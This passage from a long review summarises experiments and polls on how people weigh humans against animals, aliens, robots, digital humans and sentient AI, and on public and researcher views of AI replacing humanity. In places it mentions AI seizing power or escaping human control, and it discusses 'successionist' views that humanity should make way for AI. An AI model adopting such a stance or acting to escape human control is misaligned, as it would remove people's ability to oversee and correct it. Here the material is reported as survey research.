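|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | 86% | 14% | 1% |
| Higher | Higher | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| Lower | Lower | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| Lower | Higher | 66% | 20% | 14% |

The share of participants who saved the human fell by 20 percentage points when the chimpanzee, rather than the human, had the greater mental capacity. Even then, two thirds of participants chose the human.

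All the humans in that study were impaired. To test higher levels of mental ability, the researchers told another 253 people about technologies that might one day enhance the minds of humans and chimpanzees. Some of the imaginary chimpanzees had minds at least as good as an ordinary person's. When the human and the chimpanzee were equal, 70% of participants chose the human and 3% the chimpanzee. When the chimpanzee had the better mind, 53% chose the human and 29% the chimpanzee, and the rest thought either choice equally right. The 53% is too close to half to show that most people would choose the human in that case.

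Participants gave capability more weight when choosing between animals than between humans. In the first study, 48% preferred the more capable of two chimpanzees, but only 32% preferred the more capable of two humans. The Speciesism Scale, a questionnaire that Caviola, Everett and Faber published in 2019, measures how far people agree with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." Participants with higher scores were more likely to save the human in every human and chimpanzee pair and to prefer the more capable of two chimpanzees, but their scores did not predict how they chose between two humans.

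### Aliens, and favouring one's own kind

Some philosophers defend giving priority to severely impaired humans because humans typically have advanced minds, even if a particular person doesn't. To test whether ordinary people think this way, Caviola and colleagues invented an alien species called Atlans. Some of their 559 participants read that Atlans were typically as intelligent as humans, while others read that Atlans typically had much simpler minds. A third group read about monkeys. Every group also read about a few exceptional individuals, so the same kind of mind could belong to a typical member of one species or an unusual member of another.

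The typical intelligence of the alien species made no detectable difference to whether participants put humans first. On average, 55% put humans before Atlans from the intelligent species and 60% put them before Atlans from the simpler one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. An individual Atlan's advanced mind could make up for its being an alien, but it did not make people favour the alien. When an Atlan with an advanced mind and a human with a basic one needed help at the same time, the average answer was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, which meant flipping a coin.

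Monkeys did much worse, with 85% of participants choosing the human. In a later study, 249 people thought typical Atlans and monkeys had similar mental capacities and were about equally human-like, but they still treated the Atlans better. Of those asked whom to help, 82% put the human before the monkey and 63% put the human before the Atlan. Of those asked whether they would harm the non-human if that were the only way to help a human, 57% would harm the monkey and 35% the Atlan. Caviola and colleagues tentatively suggest that people have a specific bias against animals. If so, experiments with chimpanzees and monkeys exaggerate how strongly people would favour humans over a being that nobody thinks of as an animal, such as a machine. But people could also have a separate bias against machines.

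Someone who saves the human may believe that humans are worth more than other beings, or only that everyone should look after their own kind, as parents put their own children first without thinking that other children matter less. To separate these beliefs, the researchers varied who did the rescuing. In one story, an accident trapped chimpanzees and impaired humans of similar ability inside a building, and one individual had to decide which of them would get food. Among participants, 79% thought a human should feed the humans, and 60% thought a chimpanzee should feed the chimpanzees. Participants seem to have given some weight to both beliefs, because the two figures should have been about the same if only loyalty mattered, and most people should have wanted the chimpanzee to feed the humans if only the special worth of humans mattered.

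The clearest test of whether people think humans are worth more used two alien species, Atlans and Bredlans, both as intelligent as humans. When a human had to choose between saving a human and a Bredlan, 48% of participants said to save the human. When an Atlan, which had no member of its own species to favour, faced the same choice, only 18% said to save the human, 10% said the Bredlan and 72% said to flip a coin. The preference for the human was small and only just statistically significant, with 20 of the 110 participants choosing the human and 11 choosing the Bredlan.

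The view that everyone should favour their own kind gives humans a reason to resist being replaced by AIs that are their equals, but it doesn't imply that the world would be worse after the replacement. That would follow if humans were worth more than otherwise equal beings, but few participants seemed to think so when the rescuer was neutral. The study asked a hundred people about imaginary aliens, so it can't settle what the public thinks about machines, but it would be easy to repeat with a machine in place of the Bredlan.

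### Children and adults

Children favour humans over animals much less than adults do. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2020), in *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, asked 207 children aged five to nine and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats whose passengers couldn't swim. Participants could save one boat or say they couldn't decide.

| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
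| One human over one dog | 35% | 85% |
| One dog over one human | 28% | 8% |
| One human over one pig | 57% | 93% |
| One pig over one human | 18% | 3% |

With 100 dogs in one boat and one person in the other, 71% of the children saved the dogs and 61% of the adults saved the person. The difference between children and adults remained when the researchers excluded children who seemed to be simply picking the larger number. Children and adults also gave similar ratings of how intelligent and sentient dogs, pigs and people are, so the children did not have a higher opinion of animals' minds. The researchers also asked a smaller group what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The answers were similar, so the children were probably not just saying which animals they liked.

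These children might still have favoured humans a little because they thought humans were smarter. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) ruled out this explanation with a story about a magical snowfall that had long ago made some people and monkeys much smarter and others much less smart. Their descendants inherited the change, and all of them could feel pain and emotions equally. In the United States and Spain, 152 children aged six to ten and 155 adults decided whom to save. The table gives their average answers, where −1 means that everyone saved the person and +1 means that everyone saved the monkey.

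| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or equally smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less smart person or equally limited monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Smart person or monkey smarter than any human | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

Adults in both countries clearly favoured the person over the monkey when the two were equal, while children did so weakly or not at all. When the monkey was smarter than any human, adults were almost evenly divided and children tended to save the monkey.

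The Spanish participants also chose between saving one individual and saving five. Adults leaned slightly towards saving five smart monkeys over one equally smart person (0.16). Yet most of the American adults in the earlier study chose to save one person over 100 dogs. One difference is that nobody had told the Americans that dogs feel as much as people do. The Spanish adults, recruited in local parks and a primary school, may also have been unusually fond of animals.

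Wilks and colleagues think people may learn their strong preference for humans, perhaps in adolescence, when they find out how society uses animals. They found no change between the ages of five and nine, which fits that explanation. A learned preference is not necessarily mistaken, but this one might change if people grew up among machines they believed could feel.

### Which robots and AIs people care about

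LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019) describes a study in which a team led by Sari Nijssen and Markus Paulus asked people whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a human-looking robot or an obvious machine. Some participants first read a story in which the robot was compassionate or had its own thoughts and experiences. The more human the robot seemed, the less willing participants were to sacrifice it, and many would rather have sacrificed the injured people. In *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), Nijssen concludes that people give robots moral value under certain conditions.

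This does not mean that they valued the robot as much as a human. Many people refuse to sacrifice one person to save several, and someone who believed the robot could suffer might have refused for the same reason, without comparing what the lives were worth. The robot also had a story, while the injured people were anonymous, which may also have influenced the choice. In an earlier experiment, donors gave more to one named girl than to millions of hungry people, though they presumably did not value her life above all the others.

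*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers developed to find out which features of a product matter most to buyers. The 1,163 American participants each saw 13 pairs of artificial beings and said which being in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. The researchers described each being by seven of 11 features and set the levels of those features at random, so they could estimate how much each feature, on its own, changed the chance that people would choose a being.

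| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 24 |
| Expresses emotions | 22 |
| Recognises emotions | 18 |
| Cooperates with humans | 18 |
| Has a human-like body | 16 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12 |
| Communicates in human language | 11 |
| Acts without human control | 11 |
| Runs a complex program | 9 |

The figures compare having a feature "to a great extent" with not having it at all. On the other two features, more intelligent beings gained about 8 points, and social companions did 8 to 12 points better than AIs made for business, entertainment or experiments.

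Trying to avoid damage is one of the more direct signs that a being can be hurt, but it affected people's concern for AIs only about half as much as acting on moral judgments did. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a threat and reserve most of their concern for those with good intentions. If that is right, people may care about an AI that cooperates with them and stop caring if it tries to seize power. They would then judge a violent succession more harshly than a peaceful one, even if the machines were equally happy in both.

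The researchers described what the AIs did rather than what they felt, because some people think an AI could never feel anything. Some participants probably still took "expresses emotions" to mean that the AI had emotions. Participants also had to choose one being from every pair, even if they thought it was fine to harm both. The results therefore show which AIs people would put before other AIs, but not how much they care about any of them compared with a human.

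### Digital humans, and whether people doubt their feelings or dislike their material

One study asked people about digital humans, which are detailed computer simulations of a human body and brain. This is the closest experiments have come to asking about an AI with the same welfare as a person. The participants were about 400 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, gender and politics. Researchers told them that digital humans and chimpanzees would both have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as ordinary people. Participants then rated both from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the same as a typical human.

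| Rating | Chimpanzees | Digital humans |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 57 | 77 |
| Capacity to suffer | 87 | 54 |
| How bad it would be to harm one | 84 | 44 |

Participants thought digital humans would be smarter than chimpanzees, but that harming a digital human would be only about half as bad as harming a chimpanzee. They largely accepted that chimpanzees can suffer as much as people do, but many did not believe that digital humans can, even though they had just read that they can.

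The researchers think people care little about digital humans mainly because they doubt that computers can feel, and less because they are prejudiced against non-biological beings. Good evidence that a machine could suffer might remove that doubt, but a prejudice might persist despite any evidence, as the preference for humans over chimpanzees seems to.

The study's figures suggest that doubt about whether digital humans can suffer explains about half of the gap. Across all the ratings, each extra point for the capacity to suffer went with 0.65 more points for how bad harm would be, and each extra point for intelligence went with 0.12 more. Digital humans scored 34 points lower than chimpanzees on suffering and 19 points higher on intelligence, so we would expect people to rate harming them about 20 points less bad than harming chimpanzees (34 × 0.65 − 19 × 0.12). The actual difference was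 40 points. The rest could come from prejudice, from the idea that someone could restore a damaged digital human from a backup, or from imprecise ratings, which make the link between two opinions look weaker than it is.

The doubt that digital humans can feel may also be partly an excuse. Caviola and colleagues cite research showing that people are more inclined to deny that an animal can suffer if they think of it as food. People who would like to use digital humans as free labour might find it equally convenient to believe that digital humans feel nothing.

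After giving their ratings, participants had a conversation of four exchanges with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is weak by today's standards. It argued to half of them that harming a digital human would be as wrong as harming an ordinary person, and made the same case for chimpanzees to the other half. After the conversation, the average rating for harming a digital human rose from 44 to 57, and the rating of its capacity to suffer rose from 54 to 64. The ratings for chimpanzees had less room to rise, and the rating for harming one rose from 84 to 88.

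Some participants may have changed their answers only because they could tell what the researchers wanted. They saw their earlier ratings again and could revise them right after hearing the argument. The comparison group, who had discussed the other being, had no reason to feel the same pressure. A follow-up some weeks later would be a better test. Still, a brief conversation seems able to change what people say about digital minds, so current opinions may not last once AI systems argue their own case.

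### Signs of consciousness and human-like biology

Nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, so people infer it from how the being behaves and what it is made of. In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues studied how 652 English-speaking adults do this. The researchers described pairs of alien species that differed in only one respect, such as whether the aliens recognised themselves in a mirror. Participants then had to save one of two groups from a fire.

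The researchers wanted to know how many aliens without a feature people consider worth ten aliens with it. The first participant in each series chose whether to save ten aliens with the feature or ten without it. If that person saved the aliens with the feature, the next participant saw 11 aliens in the other group. If not, the next participant saw nine. After many participants, the number settled around the point where people were equally likely to choose either group. The table gives the results from an experiment with 212 people.

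| Feature of the ten aliens | Number of aliens without it that people valued equally |
|---|---|
| Can tell very similar objects apart | 16.2 |
| Can link a light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Recognise themselves in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Have DNA made of the same four bases as ours | 12.2 |
| Have a left and a right eye, not an upper and a lower one | 11.1 |
| Have red blood | 10.9 |
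| Have two limbs, not five | 10.1 |
| Hide when caught stealing | 9.7 |

A repeat with 390 people again found statistically significant effects for every feature except the number of limbs and the hiding. Recognising oneself in a mirror did the most to make the aliens seem conscious, but it had less effect than sharp eyesight on whom people saved. People's moral concern therefore depends on which signs of consciousness a being shows, as well as on how conscious they think it is.

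Human-like DNA made people value the aliens about a fifth more. If people were using biology only as a clue to consciousness, good evidence that a machine was conscious should make up for its lack of DNA. Participants who saved the aliens with human-like DNA also tended to rate them as more conscious, which fits this explanation. But when Mazor and colleagues tested it in a further experiment, they found no evidence that beliefs about consciousness caused the preference. People may have changed their opinion of the aliens' minds to justify their choice, or they may value human-like biology for its own sake.

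The researchers suggest that this could put a hard limit on how much moral status people will ever give AI. That conclusion seems too strong, since a few extra aliens could outweigh the preference. However, both groups of aliens were alive, and a machine differs from us far more than an alien with unfamiliar DNA.

### From saving one person to replacing humanity

No one seems to have published an experiment in which people choose between a human and an AI with equal or greater welfare. The robot dilemma involved machines with feelings, but it did not make their feelings equal to a person's. Participants in the digital human study rated harm but did not have to choose. It also seems that no one has tested how people would treat Shulman and Bostrom's "super-beneficiaries", machines that could be far happier than any human.

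Such an experiment would have to deal with participants who don't believe the machine has feelings. Disbelief was a small problem with chimpanzees. The first study in *Humans first* excluded 41 people who rated the chimpanzees' minds lower than those of equally capable humans, and including them did not change the pattern. With digital humans, the average participant accepted only about half of what the text said. Excluding everyone who disagreed would remove much of the sample, and those who remained might be unusually enthusiastic about technology. It would be better to keep everyone, ask how much they think the machine can feel, and see whether those who believe it can feel as much as a person still choose the person.

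Two beings with equal minds may still differ in how much they would lose by dying. Caviola and colleagues note that their experiments with monkeys did not take account of lifespan or wellbeing. A person usually lives decades longer than a monkey, so even someone who gave their welfare equal weight could have a reason to save the person. The same reasoning would favor saving an AI that could run for a thousand years over a person.

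Even a perfect experiment of this kind would only measure how people choose between individuals, and a preference for individual humans may not extend to humanity as a whole. In a rescue, whoever is left behind dies, but there might be no victim if humans gradually had fewer children and machines took over their work. Someone who would always save a human before a robot could accept that future, just as parents who would save their own child first can accept that other people's children will inherit the world.

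The opposite combination is also possible. A doctor may treat French and Japanese patients as equals and still think the loss of all French people, or of the French language, would be terrible. Similarly, the participants who would flip a coin between a human and an equally intelligent alien might be appalled by a future with only aliens.

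## Public surveys about AI replacing humanity

Pollsters rarely ask people directly whether they would accept machines replacing all humans. They usually ask whether AI is dangerous, whether companies are developing it too fast, or what governments should do about it. The few questions that come close to AI succession appeared in a volunteer survey tied to a book, a poll released by a campaigning think tank, and some general questionnaires about AI. With so little direct evidence, we have to infer most of what the public thinks about succession from answers to other questions.

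### Questions about AI taking over

Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, reported on the first 14,866 people to answer an online questionnaire that accompanied his book *Life 3.0*. Respondents said whether they wanted AI far beyond human level, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of the book's 12 futures they preferred. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises these futures. In one, humans and superintelligent machines live together peacefully thanks to property rights. In another, an AI runs society under strict rules and most people approve. The future closest to AI succession is "Descendants", in which AI systems replace humans but give them a graceful exit, so that people come to see the machines as their worthy children.

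Anyone could take this survey, and many of those who did had probably heard of the book, so we can't infer public opinion from the answers, even with 14,866 of them. Respondents also had to choose a favourite future, which would be a problem even with a random sample. Someone who thought "Descendants" was a good future, but would rather share the world with AI, would have picked something else. To find out how many people consider succession acceptable, researchers would have to ask about each future separately.

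In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, released a national poll of 2,000 American adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Participants read a description of "superhuman AI", which would significantly outperform the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and then said whether each of six risks was a good or a bad reason not to develop it.

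| Risk of superhuman AI | Called it a good reason not to develop it |
|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% |
| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Concentration of power in whoever creates it | 65% |
| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% |

Replacing human decision-making is the item closest to succession, and people objected to it about as often as to extinction. All six results were within five points of each other, so many participants were probably expressing a general opinion of superhuman AI rather than judging each risk separately. The similar results may therefore not mean that people think a peaceful transfer of power to machines would be as bad as everyone's death.

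Another 23% called potential extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Few of them can have wanted humanity to die out, since only about 7% of Coleman's American participants said extinction would be good. Some may have thought the risk too small to justify giving up the benefits. Others may have misread the question and answered "bad" because extinction is bad. Misreading would also help explain why only 48% of people who did poorly on a quiz about current AI called extinction a good reason not to develop it, compared with 79% of those who did well.

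Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) found that 69% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about "AI dominating humans". That total includes the 28% who were only somewhat concerned, and the scale offered three levels of concern but only one answer for people who had none. "Dominating" also suggests rule against people's will, so someone who would happily let a wise AI govern could still be concerned about domination.

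A more neutral question also drew a large majority. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans think the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. This is probably the best evidence that most Americans would not want AI systems to rule, at least in the near future.

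Pollsters have also asked about handing particular jobs to AI. In March 2026, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) asked 1,397 adults to suppose that an AI tool was proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% on both. In the same poll, 80% would not take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. Many people seem to want a human involved even when the machine is better, though wanting a second opinion on a scan may simply be sensible.

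Survey questions about replacement are usually about AI taking people's jobs. For example, the questionnaire for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a question about whether AI will be a useful tool for human experts or put them out of work. But people can want a human doctor without having an opinion about who should inhabit the Earth in a thousand years.

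### Respect for sentient AI and support for banning it

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is the most detailed source on how Americans regard machines that might have feelings. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from one wave in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 participants in total and samples designed to represent the country. In 2023, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Yet an earlier version of the paper, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), reports that 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves to be treated with respect. If both results hold for the whole country, at least 40% of Americans support a ban on sentient AI and also think it deserves respect (69 + 71 − 100).

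People can oppose creating sentient AI and still want it treated well if it exists, just as someone may object to breeding dogs that struggle to breathe and still want people to be kind to the ones already born. If we expect people to mistreat sentient machines, concern for the machines is itself a reason not to build them. The writer Ted Chiang has made this argument, and YouGov found some support for its premise in Britain, where 53% said humans would have a great deal or a fair amount of responsibility to treat a human-like AI well, but only 15% thought people would do so. Americans are less clearly pessimistic. *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, which analyses 2,401 AIMS responses, found mixed expectations about whether people would exploit sentient AIs or treat them cruelly.

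Other people may want a ban to protect humans, since a machine that deserves respect might also claim property or a vote. Only 38% of participants in 2023 supported legal rights for sentient AI. Many people seem to think that respecting an AI means not being cruel to it, more than treating it as an equal. In the 2021 wave, 82% agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from people who would deliberately cause them pain, but only 48% agreed that they belonged in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count morally.

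Some of the opposition to sentient AI may have little to do with whether machines have feelings. In 2021, 58% of respondents supported a ban on developing sentience in AI, but slightly more supported bans on AI-enhanced humans (63%) and on robot-human hybrids (65%). People who object to all three may want to keep humanity much as it is. That attitude could also lead them to oppose AI replacing humanity, but the survey did not include a question about this.

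In 2023, one in five participants believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares the public's beliefs about AI sentience with those of AI researchers.

Someone who accepts the impartial welfare view could support a ban on sentient AI while we don't know how to make it happy. But this ban alone would still allow unfeeling machines to replace us, which on the welfare view would be far worse than being replaced by happy ones. Anyone who wants to rule out both kinds of successor would also have to support the ban on smarter-than-human AI.

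### Fear for human survival

Much more polling concerns the danger that AI might kill us. In September 2026, a later edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Interviewers questioned 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

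The words "could potentially" make it easy to answer yes. Someone could reasonably be concerned whether they put the risk at 1% or think it likely. In September, 38% were very concerned about survival, the same share that had been very concerned about AI in general in March. Worry about extinction may have risen to that level after the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded the September poll, or people may have answered both questions according to how they felt about AI overall.

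When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A terrorist who used AI to design a deadly virus could cause human extinction without any AI taking humanity's place. Many of the people who fear for human survival may therefore not have been thinking of a machine takeover.

Earlier polls found much less alarm. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults from the Prolific panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, the lowest share for any of the five specific threats listed, while 42% picked nuclear war. 72% said they worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. The table shows how much the apparent level of fear depends on the question as well as the year.

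| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Which cause of human extinction is most likely? | 4% chose AI |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | How likely is AI to cause extinction in the next 10 years? | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | How likely is it in the next 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely |
| YouGov, 2023, cited by Rethink Priorities | How likely is it, with no time limit? | 44% somewhat or very likely |
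| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | How concerned are you about a potential threat to human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

The first four results come from the same spring. The 22% and 44% differ partly because of the time limit and partly because of the answer options. Someone who thought extinction slightly likely could choose that answer in the Rethink Priorities survey and not be counted in the 22%, but might have chosen "somewhat likely" in the YouGov poll and been counted in the 44%. To try to avoid presuming that AI could end humanity, YouGov listed eight other possible causes in one of its 2023 polls, asked about likelihood first, and asked about concern only if people had not called such an outcome impossible.

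In a November 2025 poll reported by Android Central, 53% of Americans called it likely that AI would destroy humanity. This does not mean that most Americans expected it, because people may call something "somewhat likely" without thinking it more likely than not. In the same poll, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, and 61% thought the same of AI never surpassing human intelligence. At least 24% must have called both likely, which makes most sense if they meant that either could happen.

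People may express a worry when a pollster suggests it but rarely think about it otherwise. In Rethink Priorities' British survey, only 9% named AI unprompted. Asking the same question repeatedly gives better evidence of a change in opinion. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed (45% and 44%).

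### How wording changes the answers

In early 2023, Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Two months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine hostile machines. Rethink Priorities also offered more degrees of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way did not have to choose the middle.

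Public opinion can look evenly divided when people choose between two balanced statements. *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (BetaNews, 2025) describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 49% said AI was just the latest in a long line of technologies that people would learn to use for their benefit. Another 49% said it was very different from earlier technologies and threatened to harm humans and society. Gallup reports that 71% of people who used generative AI every day chose the first statement, compared with 35% of those who never used it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more.

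Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five recent random-sample surveys of Americans. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, so wording alone does not explain the negative results. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Roser left out opt-in polls because they can go badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found only 3% when it asked a random sample the same question. Views can be more positive outside the United States. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries.

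Support for a ban also depends on which alternatives a poll offers. In the AIMS survey, 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. In Bryson Gillette's poll two years later, only 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% wanted it developed only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Together those groups make up 64%, close to the AIMS figure, so about half the people who support a ban when a pollster proposes one may only want a delay. Similarly, in the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, but 47% preferred to slow down. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans also want to slow AI down but not stop it.

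In late September 2026, the poll that Labow describes asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development, and 64% said it was too fast. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Of all adults, 8% said the pace was too slow and a quarter said it was about right. Someone worried about losing their job next year might say "too fast" and still be content for AI to run the world eventually.

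Sponsors choose both the questions and how to present the results. When the Future of Life Institute released its poll, it said that only 5% of Americans supported unregulated development, and its president, Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as wanting superhuman AI developed either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16% as ambiguous. The 95% must include many people who were undecided or fairly relaxed about the technology. Before answering, participants also read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks, though the text mentioned enormous benefits as well as extreme risks.

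The institute's broader finding that most people want strong rules is better supported, because Quinnipiac, which has no campaign to promote, found something similar. In its September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. But people may want rules because they fear an accident, so we can't infer from their answers what they would think if everything went well.

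### A survey about the successor itself

A better study would describe a succession that harms nobody and compare how people rate it with how they rate other futures. One group could read that humanity flourishes for a million years. A second could read that people gradually and freely stop having children, leaving the Earth empty. A third could read about the same peaceful ending, except that AI systems as happy as the humans in the first story live on for a million years. If the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 were 90, 10 and 30, the AI systems would make up for 20 of the 80 points lost when humanity ended, or a quarter.

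Researchers could then change one detail at a time for randomly chosen groups. If people rated machines that felt nothing as highly as happy ones, they would be valuing something other than welfare, perhaps the survival of human knowledge. Other versions could vary whether the machines shared human values, whether they were far happier than people, and whether the takeover was violent or a gradual loss of human control. Replacing the machines with intelligent aliens would test whether people object to machines in particular or to any nonhuman successor.

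Many people doubt that machines can feel, so the researchers would again need to compare them with people who believe machines can. They should also ask whether succession is acceptable, because people could rate it far below human survival without thinking it wrong.

With about 800 people, such a study could usually detect a ten-point difference between the share who accept happy successors and the share who accept unfeeling ones. Testing whether happiness matters more after a peaceful takeover than after a violent one would require about 3,200 people. The three waves of the AIMS survey together included slightly more than that.

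## What AI researchers and technologists say about being replaced

Some of the people who build AI say openly that it will replace humanity and that we should let it, but it is hard to find out how many of their colleagues agree. Researchers have surveyed thousands of AI specialists since 2023, but apparently haven't asked whether they would mind if AI replaced humanity. They have asked related questions, such as whether anyone should build machines that can feel and how likely AI is to cause extinction. The evidence on replacement itself is little more than one researcher's guess and the remarks of a few well-known people.

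### Whether to build machines that can feel

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* provides the best comparison between AI researchers and the public. In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The researchers had published in leading machine learning venues in 2022. The adults came from Prolific, with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part, but the invitation said only that the survey was about AI, so people with strong views on machine feelings had no special reason to sign up.

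"Subjective experience" here means experiencing the world from a point of view, including feeling pleasure and pain. Researchers and the public had similar expectations about when AI would have it. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that such an AI already existed, a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. The two groups disagreed more about what to do. The table shows how many agreed with each statement.

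| Statement | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build AI with subjective experience | 17% | 41% |
| Developers should actively try to build it | 41% | 27% |
| Governments should ban it | 15% | 31% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% | 59% |
| It should be free to act without others controlling it | 29% | 33% |
| Society should protect its welfare for its own sake | 46% | 43% |
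| Society should protect humans' welfare for their own sake | 98% | 96% |

Each participant saw a random half of the statements about building, banning and danger, so those figures come from about 260 researchers and 385 members of the public, but the 24-point gap on "never build" is still far too large to be due to chance. Part of the gap may reflect who goes into the field. Among the researchers, 85% were men, compared with 48% of the public, and 61% said they were not at all religious, compared with 33% of the public.

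A researcher might want to build a machine that feels in order to learn how consciousness works, and still expect people to stay in charge. Support for freeing such machines from human control was similar among the researchers and the public, since chance could easily explain the difference between 29% and 33%.

Nearly everyone in both groups wanted society to protect human welfare, but a successionist could agree, since someone can want a good life for every person now alive and still be content for them to be among the last. Shiller, for example, argues that humanity should make way for artificial minds but rules out force. The published questionnaire has no item on human survival or replacement, although it omits some questions that the AI researchers answered for a separate study.

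### Forecasts of extinction, and worries about it

The most quoted survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest, because AI has since advanced faster than most respondents expected. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts collected in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

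These figures don't measure whether the respondents would mind. Someone who looks forward to AI successors might give a higher chance of extinction than someone who dreads them. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent could count a peaceful handover of power. Another question concerned the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", which left respondents no obvious way to say that extinction could be a good outcome.

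Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers also objected to how the survey framed its questions and to who funded it. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's organisation, replied in its *FAQ* that four different wordings had produced similar answers, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. That answers the complaint that one loaded question produced the result, but it doesn't show that AI researchers can forecast extinction. A bigger change of format might also have altered their answers, as it did for the college graduates whose median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

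*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) also criticises Grace's survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. The team, at University College London, instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In summer 2024 they invited almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. The response rate was 7.6%. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% named aligning or controlling AI, and 1.0% named the loss of human agency or meaning. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology and worry mainly about how people will use it.

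That may be true, but a person can have only one greatest worry. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction might still name misinformation, because it is already happening. People who think a takeover is impossible and people who would welcome one would not name it either. So the 3.4% is no better than Grace's 5% as a guide to who would accept being replaced.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's earlier report on the same survey, reports that researchers want AI to reflect human values. This suggests that successionists are a minority in the field, since many of them think it wrong to tie AI to human values at all. However, a successionist might also want AI to have human values so that it can safely inherit the world.

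Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the UCL survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The surveys by Grace and Dreksler also came before these models. Researchers may think differently now that AI is much more capable.

### Andrew Critch's estimates

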